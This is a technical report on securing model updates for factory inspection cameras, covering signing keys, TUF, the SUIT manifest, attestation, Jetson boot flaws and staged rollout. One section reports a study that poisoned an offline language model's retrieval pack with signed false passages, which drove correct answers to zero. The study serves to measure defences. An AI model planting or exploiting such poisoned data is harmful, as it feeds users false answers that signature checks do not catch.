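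*A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) requires a device to check the signature before it interprets any part of the manifest, so that a forged manifest cannot exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. The device then checks that the update is meant for it, fetches the files, installs them and verifies the result. It must also protect the manifest from changes between the signature check and the installation, or an attacker could replace it.

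### Separate keys for separate jobs

A supplier must do some signing automatically on a connected server, where keys are easiest to steal. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification begun in 2009, deals with this by dividing signing among four roles.

| Role | What it signs | Where its key belongs | What a thief with only this key could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all the roles | Offline, with several holders | Take over every device, if the thief has enough root keys |
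| Targets | The hashes and sizes of approved files | Offline | Approve a malicious file, but not publish it without the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current file lists | Offline or online | Nothing useful without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, signed again at regular intervals | Online | Hide new updates from devices |

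A device checking for an update first downloads the small timestamp file. If the snapshot hash in that file has changed, the device fetches the new snapshot, then the list of approved files, then the update, and checks each one against the one before. The snapshot prevents a mix-and-match attack, in which an attacker combines files that the supplier never released together.

With this arrangement, an attacker who broke into a supplier's update storage, as in the cPGuard case, could have withheld updates but could not have made customers install a fake one unless the supplier also kept its targets, snapshot and timestamp keys there.

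Changing the root keys is the most delicate step. A device accepts a new root list only if it is signed with enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones. The device must also accept the lists in order, according to FINOS's *tool release metadata*, which documents one implementation from an open-source foundation for the financial industry. A spare camera stored with root list 3 would have to accept lists 4, 5 and 6 before list 7, so the plant must keep the old lists.

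The regular timestamp lets a device notice a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps presenting an outdated version as the latest. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls it "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The objection is stronger in a factory that blocks its cameras from the internet, because the timestamps would keep expiring there. A sensible compromise is for the fleet manager to run the full set of TUF checks and for each camera to check a single signed manifest.

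### The status of the IETF manifest

The IETF's format for that manifest, SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things), is not yet a published standard. The IETF's steering group has approved it, but according to the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*, by early September 2026 it had spent 554 days in the queue for final editing. The editors were waiting for another document that it refers to. The current version, draft 37, dates from 18 June.

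Hannes Tschofenig, an editor of the SUIT manifest draft, wrote in IETF's *Minor comments on draft-suit-manifest-34* (2026) that only minor changes were still possible. A camera maker can therefore adopt the format now with little risk, though a buyer should ask which draft a product follows. A companion document on encryption lists machine-learning models among the things a SUIT manifest can deliver.

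A device can support SUIT without using all of its protections. Devices must be able to check the version number, vendor and class, but support for a unique identifier for each device is optional. The manifest can carry several signatures, and the device's own rules determine whether one is enough.

### Expiry and revocation without a trusted clock

A device needs to know today's date to check whether an update has expired, which is a problem in a plant cut off from outside networks. A camera with a dead clock battery may start up with a date years in the past and accept an expired update. If its date is too far in the future, it will refuse valid ones. An attacker on the plant network can cause either problem by impersonating the local time server.

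The stored version number still works without a clock, so it should be the main defence. A camera can also store the latest date it has seen in a validly signed manifest and reject any earlier date. The date needs its own field because the IETF allows suppliers to use the date and time as the version number, but requires devices to treat that version number only as a number.

An engineer can also supply the missing date. The camera or fleet manager shows the update's expiry date and asks the engineer to confirm it. Moran and colleagues consider this adequate against an attacker on the network, but not when the engineer is the attacker.

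Expiry periods have to suit the plant's delivery schedule. If a technician brings in updates every 90 days, an update that expires after 30 days will be unusable for two-thirds of the time between visits. A 120-day period leaves a month for delays, but it gives an attacker up to 120 days to install an outdated version on a camera that has missed newer ones.

Revocation has a similar gap, because the cameras will accept anything signed with a stolen key until they receive the list of revoked keys. This is a good reason to agree in advance on emergency delivery by courier. The supplier can sign the list and give it its own rising number, so that nobody can substitute an older one. The technician should install this list before any other files. An isolated camera also cannot detect whether someone is withholding updates, but an engineer can check by calling the supplier on a known phone number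 and asking for the latest version number.

### Nine attacks on a Raspberry Pi

In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) measured how much overhead these extra checks add and what they stop. They ran a language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer, with no network access. The model answered questions using 950 stored text passages. They distributed the passages and their search index as a "knowledge pack" with a signed manifest of hashes.

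The tests covered two versions of the checking program. The basic version accepted a pack if any trusted key had signed it and the hashes matched. The layered version also checked the version number, expiry date, key revocation and compatibility with the installed search model.

| Pack | Basic check | Layered check |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accept | Accept |
| Older pack | Accept | Reject |
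| Current version issued again | Accept | Reject |
| Expired pack | Accept | Reject |
| Pack for a different search model | Accept | Reject |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accept | Reject |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | Accept | Reject |
| Pack signed with an unknown key | Reject | Reject |
| Pack with an altered passage | Reject | Reject |
| Pack with an index from a different build | Reject | Reject |
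| Validly signed pack with false passages | Accept | Accept |

The basic check accepted six of the nine attacks on the update process, while the layered check stopped all nine. The layered check took almost no extra time, with a median of 4.55 milliseconds compared with 4.53 for the basic one. Preparing the passages for searching took the same computer almost 29 minutes, so it makes sense for a publisher to prepare and sign packs elsewhere.

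The pack that named the wrong key is in the table because the researchers' program originally accepted it. Each manifest stated which key had signed it. The program checked the signature against every key it knew, including the revoked one, but looked up only the stated key on the revocation list. Someone who had stolen the revoked key could therefore sign with it, name the current key and pass both checks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw during a review, changed the program to check the signature against the stated key only, and repeated all the tests. A buyer who sees "supports key revocation" on a camera's data sheet cannot tell whether the camera has the same flaw.

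The tests also assumed that an attacker could not reset the stored version number, and that the device would install exactly the bytes it had checked. Real cameras may not meet these conditions. If a factory reset sets the number back to zero, someone who can press the reset button can install any earlier version that has not expired.

### A poisoned pack with a valid signature

For the last test, the researchers chose 30 questions that the language model had answered correctly. For each, they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a false answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the new pack with the publisher's current key. Both versions of the checking program rightly accepted it, since everything in the manifest was correct.

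Correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The model gave the planted answer 14 times, declined to answer 15 times and gave a different answer once. On average, the false passages filled 2.9 of the 3 places for text the model reads before answering.

Checks on the answers hardly helped. One stopped the system from answering when the stored passages were too different from the question, but the false passages were especially similar to the question because they repeated it. Two others checked whether the passages contained and supported the answer. Together, these two reduced the number of planted answers only from 14 to 13, because the false passages supported the false answers.

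The findings on the nine attacks should carry over well to inspection cameras, because a signature check works the same way whether the file contains text or weights. Checking a camera's model would take more than 4.5 milliseconds, because larger files take longer to hash and to read from storage. "Compatibility" would also depend on different things, such as the camera's processor, the picture size and the type of part being inspected.

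The figures for the poisoned pack cannot be used to estimate how many defects a malicious scratch detector would miss, because a scratch detector does not look up passages. The closest equivalent is an inspection method such as PatchCore, which stores features from pictures of good parts and compares each new part with them. An attacker who added features from scratched housings to the stored set could make the camera treat scratches as normal. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis did not test this, but the signature check would accept such a set if it were signed with the right key.

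### Stolen keys and test keys

Attackers have used stolen signing keys against industrial equipment. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, included Windows drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. In 2022 a criminal group leaked two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates. Both had expired, but Windows did not enforce the expiry dates and still accepted drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used the certificates to sign malware.

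A supplier can also compromise its own security without a theft. In July 2024 the firmware-security company Binarly disclosed a problem it called PKfail. Hundreds of computer models from well-known makers used test keys from American Megatrends, a firmware supplier, as the master keys for their start-up checks. The keys' names included warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST" because manufacturers were supposed to replace them before selling the computers. The private half of one such key had leaked through a public code repository, so an attacker with administrator access to an affected computer could approve malicious start-up software.

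A plant can look for this mistake without special equipment if the supplier provides the fingerprint of each product's public key. The same key in cameras from two unrelated makers would be a clear warning, as would a key with "test" in its name.

### Protecting the key and recording its use

A hardware security module (HSM) stops a thief from copying the private key, though BO Team could still have used one to sign files at the Russian developer. The module is still worth having because an intruder can no longer sign files once the supplier has removed them, and the supplier may be able to tell from the module's records which files to revoke.

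For large fleets and critical equipment, Moran and colleagues recommend preparing manifests in a protected environment, such as a computer with no network connection. They say that a networked computer with an HSM does not meet this standard. Isolation is practical because a manifest is small enough to carry on a memory stick. But isolation helps only if the person signing compares the hashes in the manifest with a trusted record, such as a printed list from the test laboratory. Otherwise, malware on the build server can put the hash of a malicious file in the manifest, and the isolated computer will sign it.

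A public signing log makes secret use of a key harder. Sigstore's log only allows new entries, so nobody can quietly remove an old one. When a customer verifies a model, the software also checks that the signature is in the log. If the supplier has released nine models this year and finds ten signatures under its name, someone else has probably used its identity.

A public log of signatures does not block an unauthorized signature, and it is useful only if someone reads it. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, software for signing and checking models, tells signers to watch for unexpected entries. An isolated plant can't watch the public log, but the signature file can include the details of the log entry for a camera or fleet manager to check offline. A public log also reveals when a supplier releases models. Companies that object can run a private log, but then fewer outsiders can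 notice misuse.

### Who should hold the final key

If the cameras require only the supplier's key to accept an update, updates arrive quickly and the plant has little to manage. However, anyone who compromises the supplier can send updates directly to all 200 cameras. Even a legitimate update can cause harm. Moran and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer removing a feature that a customer relies on for safety, perhaps without knowing that anyone uses it that way.

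An integrator knows the production line better, but it usually works for many factories, so a single stolen key could expose all of them. A small integrator may also go out of business long before the cameras wear out.

The plant has the strongest reason to refuse a bad update, so it should hold the final signing key for models and settings. Someone then has to look after the key for perhaps 15 years, and an urgent security fix may have to wait for a signature. The extra signature adds very little protection if an engineer signs updates without testing them, and none against an intruder on the fleet manager if the key is stored there.

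The best arrangement requires both the supplier's signature, which shows where the update came from, and the plant's signature, which permits its installation. The IETF draft also describes access lists that limit each key to certain parts of a device. The camera maker's key could then be valid for firmware, the model supplier's only for the model file, and the integrator's only for settings. A thief with the model supplier's key could not replace the firmware.

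Many cameras do not allow this, because their makers have fixed a single key in the hardware. The plant can still block the maker's server and have the fleet manager install only firmware that the plant has also signed. This is weaker, since an attacker who gets past the fleet manager needs only the maker's signature. For the plant's own signature, three employees could each keep a key on a hardware token, with any two needed to approve an update. The plant could then still sign updates if one token were lost, and someone who stole a single token could not approve an update alone.

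## Secure boot and remote attestation

By checking an update's signature, a camera can verify who approved the files it is about to install. Months later, the plant may want to know what the camera is running. In secure boot, each start-up stage runs the next only if its signature is valid. Measured boot records a hash of each stage but doesn't necessarily stop any. In remote attestation, a device signs a report of what it is running, and another system checks the report.

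Suppose an intruder has changed one file on one of the plant's 200 cameras: the operating system's kernel.

| Mechanism | What happens at the next start | What the plant notices |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The stage before the kernel finds an invalid signature and refuses to run it | A camera that does not start, or that starts from a backup copy |
| Measured boot | The stage before the kernel records the unexpected hash, then runs the kernel anyway | Nothing, unless someone reads the record |
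| Remote attestation | The camera sends its signed boot record to a server, which finds the unexpected hash | An alarm, and perhaps a camera that other machines refuse to deal with |

If the intruder instead installed an old kernel that the supplier had signed, secure boot would run it unless the camera also checked version numbers. A server that compared the kernel's hash with the current version's would detect the substitution. If the intruder changed the model file, all three mechanisms could fail to detect it, because the chain of checks often ends before the model.

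### From the key in the chip to the model

An industrial computer built around a Jetson module starts roughly like this:

1. The processor runs code that the chip maker fixed in read-only memory. This code checks the first firmware stage against keys whose fingerprints are in the chip's one-time fuses.
2. Each firmware stage checks the next. One of them also starts a small second operating system in a protected area of the processor.
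3. The last firmware stage checks the Linux kernel and the initrd, a small temporary file system whose scripts prepare the main disk.
4. Those scripts unlock the main disk, and Linux continues from there.
5. Linux starts the inference program, which loads the model file.

The signature checks commonly stop after step 3. The main disk changes whenever the computer writes logs or receives new settings and models, so a single signature for the whole disk would soon be invalid. The inference program can check the model's signature when it loads the file, but an intruder who can replace the model can often also replace the inference program with one that skips the check.

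According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), a device can prove which model version it has only if the start-up record includes the model file, and many deployments do not include it. With Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, the kernel hashes chosen files before using them and adds the hashes to this record, but an engineer has to write rules that cover the model.

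The rules should also cover the settings, including the score at which a scratch counts as a defect. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a single chain of hashes for the inference program, the model's weights, its instructions and the security settings. A camera could use the same chain, with the defect threshold in place of the instructions.

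On very small devices, the model is sometimes part of the firmware, so the start-up code checks both together. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025) describes a prototype that works this way on an STM32H5, a microcontroller that costs far less than a Jetson. The disadvantage is that every new model requires a firmware update and a restart.

### Why a later program cannot erase the record

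Measured boot keeps its record in a register of a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip or a protected program that does the same job. Software cannot write a value of its choice to this register. It can only add a component, and the TPM then calculates:

new value = H(old value || H(component))

H is a hash function, and || means writing one value after the other. The register returns to its starting value only when the device restarts.

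A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the effect. The register starts at 00, and H of any joined number is its remainder after division by 97. The bootloader, which loads the kernel, has the hash 12, the kernel has 34, and the inference program has 56.

- Bootloader: 00 || 12 = 0012, which leaves 12.
- Kernel: 12 || 34 = 1234, which leaves 70.
- Inference program: 70 || 56 = 7056, which leaves 72.

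The plant expects 72. If an intruder installs a malicious kernel with the hash 35, the second step gives 71 and the third gives 75.

The malicious kernel cannot prevent this, because the bootloader added 35 to the register before the kernel started running. The kernel could try to correct the total by adding an invented component. This is easy in the toy version, where adding a component with the hash 53 after 71 gives 7153, which leaves 72. With SHA-256, the kernel would need to find an input that produces a specific 256-bit value, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

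The device also keeps a readable list of the components it has added, because the final value alone would not show which one had changed. A server repeats the calculation from the list and compares the result with the register. If malware edits the list, the result will not match the register.

Remote attestation depends on the code that makes the first measurement. A malicious first stage could record the hash of a clean bootloader and run a different one. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the IETF's description of how attestation systems work, therefore starts the chain of measurements with code that is very hard to modify, such as a program in read-only memory.

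### How a camera proves its state

The IETF divides the work among several roles. One company or computer can hold more than one of them.

| IETF role | Who might hold it in the plant | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The camera | Measures its software and signs the result |
| Verifier | A server on the plant's network | Compares the result with the expected values |
| Relying party | The fleet manager, or a gateway in front of a PLC | Decides what the camera may do |
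| Reference value provider | The camera maker for firmware, the plant for models | Supplies the expected values |
| Endorser | The chip maker or camera maker | Vouches that the camera's signing key is in genuine hardware |

The verifier sends the camera a fresh challenge, usually a long random number. The camera signs the challenge together with its register values, using a private key that never leaves the protected hardware. The verifier then checks the signature, the challenge and the values. Without the challenge, an intruder could record the camera's answer before installing malware and send it again afterward. Espressif's documentation describes the same exchange for its inexpensive microcontrollers.

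Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways of passing on the result. A camera can obtain a signed result from the verifier and show it to other machines like a passport. Alternatively, the machine deciding whether to trust the camera can forward the camera's answer to the verifier, as in a background check. The passport suits a factory because a PLC gateway has to process only one simple message, and the cameras can keep working while the verifier is down. The passport's lifetime is a compromise between tolerating such outages and limiting an intruder's access. If it is valid for 24 hours, an intruder who takes over a camera one minute after it passes the check keeps the camera's access for almost a day.

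The attestation result can also control a timer in the protected hardware that restarts the device if no fresh result arrives in time. Birkholz and colleagues suggest this as a defence against malware that blocks restarts to keep updates out and hold a fleet of devices for ransom. The plant would have to make sure that a network fault could not restart 200 production-line cameras mid-shift.

### Giving the camera the key to its model

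Attestation can also decide whether a camera gets to use its model at all. The camera stores the model in encrypted form and receives the key only after passing. Benlloch-Lopez, Viel-Vazquez and colleagues (2025), in *Threat Modeling for Enhancing Security of IoT Audio Classification Devices*, set out the steps for devices that recognise sounds, and they would be the same for a camera:

1. The device starts, and its TPM records each stage.
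2. The device opens an encrypted connection to a key server. Each side proves its identity, and the device sends its signed record.
3. The server checks the record and its own rules, which can include where the device is and what time it is.
4. If everything is in order, the server sends a one-time key for the part of the disk that contains the models.
5. The device unlocks that part of the disk and erases its copy of the key.

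If the device fails a check, the models stay locked. A thief who stole a camera would get only an encrypted file. The design does not protect the models from malware that arrives later, because the unlocked disk is readable while the camera runs. Benlloch-Lopez and colleagues have published a plan for testing the system but no measurements.

The plant now depends on the key server whenever a camera starts. If the key server does not come back after a power failure, none of the 200 cameras can inspect anything. At 2 million parts per 24-hour day, each hour of waiting affects about 83,000 parts. Keeping the key server inside the plant avoids depending on the internet connection as well, and a second server in reserve can take over if the first fails.

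*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect a model without a server. The model's distributor burns a secret key into the device's fuses, and only software in the protected area can use it to decrypt the model. This works without a connection, so it suits an isolated plant. But the device does not have to prove anything before it decrypts the model, and nobody can withhold the key from a device that later fails a check.

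### Small devices and small protected areas

Many small processors have a feature called Arm TrustZone, which splits the processor into a normal side that runs ordinary software and a secure side whose memory the normal side cannot read. The secure side keeps the attestation key and signs the attestation reports. *RFC 9783* specifies a common format for these reports, which describes the device and its firmware but has no standard fields for an AI model.

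*Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* proposes two attestation reports. The first covers the device and uses the chip maker's key. The second covers the model, including its version, source and hash, and uses a key from the device maker or another company. The second report also contains the verifier's challenge and a hash of the first report. This hash prevents anyone from combining a healthy device's report with a model report from elsewhere.

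Reporting the firmware and the model separately shortens the verifier's list of acceptable results. If the plant has approved three firmware versions and four models, a single value covering both would have 3 × 4 = 12 acceptable results. With separate reports, the verifier needs only 3 + 4 = 7.

On the STM32H5, the device report took 15.2 milliseconds. Both reports together took 27.8 milliseconds and totaled 1,084 bytes. If each of the 200 cameras sent both reports once an hour, each would spend less than 0.001% of its time on them, and all 200 together would send about 217 kilobytes over the network each hour.

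The 27.8 milliseconds do not include hashing the model, because the device used a hash stored during set-up. The report would therefore not reveal later changes to the model. Hashing the model afresh might not reveal a change either, because the ordinary application passes the model to the secure side in pieces. Malware that controlled the application could probably pass along a clean copy and run an altered one, if it found room for both. When the report also described every layer of the model, attestation took up to six times as long as one inference.

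A more ambitious approach protects the inference itself. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary attestation shows what software a device has installed, but not what the device then computes. Its system signs a proof that a particular model produced a particular result from an image that arrived through the device's own camera connection.

Memory was the main obstacle because the test board has 64 kilobytes on the secure side and the small image model needs 76. The model therefore runs in ordinary memory that the secure side temporarily closes to all other programs. Only the last three layers, about half of the model, are secret and encrypted. The code on the secure side fell from 34,865 lines to 1,523, which leaves fewer places for a dangerous mistake.

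The protection added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference of 1,161 milliseconds, but signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds. The total of about 1.4 seconds is far above the 500-millisecond limit for visual inspection, although a smart camera has a much faster processor than this board. A plant could save time by requesting proofs for only some parts, but malware on the device would detect which results needed a proof and could falsify the others.

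Larger devices have limits too. Vandenberghe and colleagues tried to run the image model MobileNetV2 on the secure side of a Jetson AGX Orin, but the finished program was 14.9 megabytes, too large for the secure operating system to load. To get around this, they used WebAssembly, a portable program format that needs a small interpreter or compiler on the device. Inference on the secure side was 5.6% slower than with the same WebAssembly program on the normal side, and took about twice as long as with an ordinary Linux program running the same model.

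The secure side also could not use the GPU or more than one processor core at a time. The GPU is the main reason to buy a Jetson, so few plants would accept running their inspection model there. The secure side would be more practical for a small program that only checks and signs the model's results.

Keeping a spare copy of the software, so that a device can recover from a failed update, also takes up storage. The STM32H5 prototype has 1,282 kilobytes left for a model once the other software is installed, but only 641 if it keeps two copies of everything.

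### The Jetson start-up flaws of 2026

On 31 March 2026 NVIDIA disclosed three flaws in the start-up software of its Jetson computers. The most serious was in the initrd, whose scripts prepare the main disk. Someone with physical access to the device could exploit this flaw to run their own code without a password, according to NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026) describes the second flaw, in which the initrd left a protected program that handles disk keys available for too long. This could expose secrets to someone with physical access.

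The third flaw was an unsafe default setting that could expose encrypted data on devices with the same machine ID, which is supposed to be unique. This matters for large fleets because an integrator who copies one prepared disk to 200 cameras can easily give them all the same ID. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24148* recorded no known attacks using this flaw as of 1 April.

A plant that promptly installed the March fixes was still vulnerable. In May, researchers at ONEKEY, a European product-security company, found another flaw in the initrd during an audit. They reported it to NVIDIA a week later and published it on 3 September. Kaiser's *Security Advisory* rates its severity 7.0 out of 10 and lists the affected releases. A bulletin from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, covers the March fixes.

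| Jetson Linux branch | Release with the March fixes | Releases with the flaw ONEKEY found | Release that fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35.6.4 | 35.6.4 | 35.6.5 |
| 36 | 36.5 | 36.5.0 | 36.5.2 |
| 38 | 38.4 | 38.2.0, 38.2.1 and 38.4.0 | None by 3 September |
| 39 | – | 39.2.0 | 39.2.1 |

An attacker again needed physical access, but could then take full control of the computer and obtain the key to its encrypted disk. With that key, the attacker could copy or replace the inspection model.

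Kaiser considers NVIDIA's design sound. The disk's key comes from a program in the protected area, and the device is supposed to close access to that program before anyone can log in. Secure boot also worked as intended, because the start-up script was NVIDIA's own and had not changed. But a signature on a script guarantees only the script's text, not the data it reads later. This script read a setting from a place an attacker could write to, and could be made to run that setting as a command.

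Measured boot might not have helped either, because the script's hash matched the expected value. A verifier could have detected the attack only if the boot measurements had also included the altered settings.

Kaiser recommends installing the fixed release. A plant that has to wait can put a password on the device's start-up menu and should replace the default key in the fuses with its own. Locked cabinets also help, but they don't protect cameras sent out for repair. When a camera returns, a technician should reinstall its software and give its disk a new key before reconnecting it.

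### What a passing camera may still hide

Attestation compares hashes to check that a device is running the expected software, but it doesn't check whether that software is trustworthy. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) states that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". If the plant had approved a scratch detector with a backdoor, all 200 cameras would correctly report that they were running it. For ordinary software, an expected hash gives more assurance if independent experts have read the source code and can build the same file from it. Nobody can read a model's weights in this way, so its expected hash gives only as much assurance as the tests the plant ran before approving it.

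A camera can also change after the check. The boot record shows only what the camera loaded at start-up, so it stays the same if an intruder later alters the weights in memory, as Eclypsium did in its demonstration. Asking for a new report every minute would not help, because the camera would sign the same register values each time.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), describes IoTCloak, which uses a processor feature that raises an alarm when a program tries to write to the memory holding the model. *AttestLLM* (2025) regularly checks a few layers of a language model from inside the protected area, and resets the device if they fail. Checking a few layers saves time but can miss a small change. If an intruder has altered one layer of a 50-layer model and each check covers five layers chosen at random, the chance of missing the change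 is 90% for one check and 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, for 20 checks.

Malware can also move around in memory to avoid detection during a slow check. *SMARM+* (2026) examines reading the blocks of memory in a secret random order, a defence for devices that have to keep working during the check. If the malware fills one of 100 blocks and jumps to a random block after each reading, its chance of escaping one full check is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its chance of escaping ten full checks is about 0.004%. Restarting the cameras every night is simpler and removes malware that exists only in memory, but it doesn't fix the flaw that let the malware in.

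The attestation report may also omit part of the hardware. Oesch and colleagues warn that measuring only the main processor leaves an attached accelerator unverified. Attestation would not reveal a hardware implant on the wire between the camera and the PLC either.

Somebody with tools and time can attack the protected area itself. In TEE.fail, researchers put a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys, including keys that let an attacker sign a clean attestation report for any software. A Jetson's memory is harder to reach because it is soldered on, unlike the plug-in memory in those servers. But TrustZone does not by itself encrypt memory, and both Kiri and colleagues and Vandenberghe and colleagues exclude invasive physical attacks from their claims. Some related attacks need only software, such as CLKSCREW, cited by Oesch and colleagues, which broke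 TrustZone by misusing the processor's power controls.

False alarms are likely to be a more common problem than broken hardware. After each update, the verifier needs new expected values, or it will reject every camera that has correctly installed the new version. If it also keeps the old values, it will accept a camera that an attacker has returned to the old version. NVIDIA's *JetPack releases with Security Fixes* illustrates the difficulty. After a Jetson security update to version 36.4.7, users reported camera problems, and NVIDIA advised those affected to return to 36.4.4, which lacked the security fix. A plant that had deleted the values for 36.4.4 would have had to restore them before those cameras could pass attestation.

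Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to use comparisons other than an exact match, so a rule could accept any approved firmware from version 36.5.2 onwards. The plant could also accept an older version, but only on named cameras and until a given date.

An attacker who controls the verifier can approve a compromised camera or reject all 200 healthy ones and stop production. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the verifier should first prove its own state to the machines that rely on it. This helps against malware on the verifier, but not against a stolen administrator password that lets someone change the expected values. The verifier should therefore run on a different computer from the fleet manager, with different administrators. Otherwise, one intruder could install a malicious model and add its hash to the approved list. *LiteAtt* proposes replacing the central verifier with checks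 that small devices run on each other when they connect. This removes the single point of failure, but gives the plant many more devices to keep correctly configured.

### Who decides what the plant's cameras may run

Some critics also object to attestation even when it works as designed. In 2002 Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, called this family of technologies "treacherous computing" because it can give control of a computer to its manufacturer instead of its owner. Birkholz and colleagues write that a manufacturer may want to hide a model from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves".

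The system built by Kiri and colleagues lets a model's supplier limit how many inferences a customer can run. A factory camera that checks 10,000 parts a day, with one inference per part, would reach a limit of one million after 100 days and stop unless the supplier renewed its permission. A supplier that controls the key server could also stop the camera by refusing to release keys after a price dispute, and a bankrupt supplier might stop it by accident. An encrypted model is also harder for the plant to scan for backdoors. If the device's fuses hold only the supplier's key, the plant can't install other software once support ends.

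Suppliers reply that a good model is expensive to train and that, without protection, anyone who buys or steals a camera could copy it. That is a fair reason to encrypt the model, but a much weaker one for making a paying customer's production depend on the supplier's server every time a camera restarts.

Device owners can control attestation themselves instead of leaving it to the supplier. *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a proposed format for expected values that can come from manufacturers, distributors or device owners. Birkholz and colleagues add that owners can run their own endorser, which vouches only for devices they own. The plant's verifier would then reject an identical camera that an attacker had bought and connected. This gives the plant some power over its supplier, because the cameras would report an unexpected hash if the supplier changed the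 firmware without notice.

This reply holds only if the plant runs the verifier and can unlock its models without asking the supplier. The plant can check the second condition before it buys 200 cameras by disconnecting a sample camera from the supplier's service, restarting it and seeing whether it still inspects parts. Some cameras store permission for days or weeks, so the plant should repeat the test after that permission expires.

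## Testing an update and releasing it in stages

Attestation can confirm that all 200 cameras run the approved model, but someone first has to decide whether to approve it. For an inspection camera, this means testing the new model on stored pictures, then on parts moving down the production line, and then running it on a growing share of the cameras.

CISA and its partners recommend that operators test any AI system in a plant in a similar order, first on equipment set aside for testing, then on a realistic copy of the production system with real hardware attached, and only then in production. The table applies this order to a new scratch detector. The limits in the table are illustrative, but a model as good as the old one would rarely break them by chance.

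| Stage | Cameras and time | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | One spare camera of each type, about 90 minutes | The model catches at least 967 of 1,000 defects, wrongly rejects at most 33 of 10,000 good parts and answers within 500 milliseconds | It breaks any of these limits or crashes |
| Shadow mode | 5 cameras, 3 days | The new model finds real defects at least as well as the old one | The old model clearly wins the disagreements over real defects |
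| Canary group | 5 cameras, at least 8 days | Reject counts match those of cameras with the old model | A camera restarts by itself, rejects fall too far, or the group catches fewer than 190 of 200 known bad parts |
| Larger waves | 20 more cameras for 2 days, then 60 more for 1 day | The canary conditions still hold | Any canary stop condition occurs |
| Full release | The remaining 115 | No new fault appears for 30 days | A fault appears; all cameras return to the old model |

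### The fixed test set

A fixed test set is a collection of pictures with known answers that the plant uses for every version, so that it can compare the results. The plant should run the final converted file on the same type of camera that the production line uses. The engineers should record the file's hash and release exactly that file. If someone converts the model again after the test, the test doesn't cover the new file.

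The limit of 967 allows for chance. A model that catches 98% of defects will find about 980 of 1,000, with a typical variation, or standard deviation, of √(1,000 × 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 4.4. A result falls three standard deviations below average only about once in 740 tries, so the limit is set at 980 − 3 × 4.4 ≈ 967. A model that catches only 90% would find about 900, far too few to pass.

A model can score well overall and still miss too many defects of one kind. Suppose the test set contains 30 pictures of cracks beside bolt holes and the model catches them all. As a rule of thumb, after n tries without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. With 30 pictures, the model might still miss nearly 10% of such cracks. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the plant would need about 300 pictures without a miss.

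The plant should keep at least some of the test pictures secret from the supplier. Otherwise the supplier may train the model on them, which would inflate its test results, and an intruder at the supplier could check that a harmful version still passes. CISA and its partners also warn against exposing production data in test environments. A spy could easily steal pictures of unreleased products from a forgotten test computer.

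### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new model runs on live data while the old model still makes the decisions. The camera gives each picture to both models, sends the old model's answer to the PLC and logs the new model's answer. If a camera lacks the memory or speed to run two models, the plant can copy its pictures to an industrial computer and run the new model there, although this does not test how fast the new model runs on the camera.

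Suppose the update cuts detection from 98% to 90%. The old model catches 49 of the 50 defective parts that pass a camera each day, and the new one catches 45. If the old model also catches everything the new one does, their outputs differ on four defective parts per camera per day. A person who inspects those four will find real scratches on all of them.

Five cameras produce 20 such disagreements a day. If the models were equally good, each would win about half. The plant could stop the trial when the old model's lead exceeds three times the square root of the number of disagreements. After one day that threshold is 3 × √20 ≈ 13, so a lead of 20 would end the trial.

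The inspectors will have to look at more than 20 pictures a day, because the two models will also disagree about good parts. Each model wrongly rejects about 20 good parts per camera per day. If they never reject the same good part, this adds 40 disagreements per camera, or 200 across five cameras, and brings the total to 220. At ten seconds per picture, the inspectors will need about 37 minutes a day.

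In shadow mode, both models inspect the same parts, so an improvement in the castings cannot distort the comparison. But the comparison does not reveal defects that both models miss, and if an attacker has compromised the old model, both may give the same wrong answer. The new model's answers also never reach the machine that removes rejected parts, so shadow mode does not test that connection.

### The canary group

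The canary group is the few devices that receive an update first, and the new model now makes the decisions on them. If it catches only 90% of defects, five canary cameras let through 20 extra defective parts a day, compared with 800 if the plant had updated all 200 cameras.

Many plants would watch the number of rejects, since the cameras already count them. This is a slow way to find the problem, because rejects fall only from about 69 to 65 per camera per day:

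- daily fall per camera: 68.9 − 64.9 = 4
- chance variation for one camera on one day: √68.9 ≈ 8.3
- over n camera-days, the fall adds up to 4n and the chance variation to 8.3 × √n
- the fall equals three standard deviations when 4n = 3 × 8.3 × √n, so n ≈ 39

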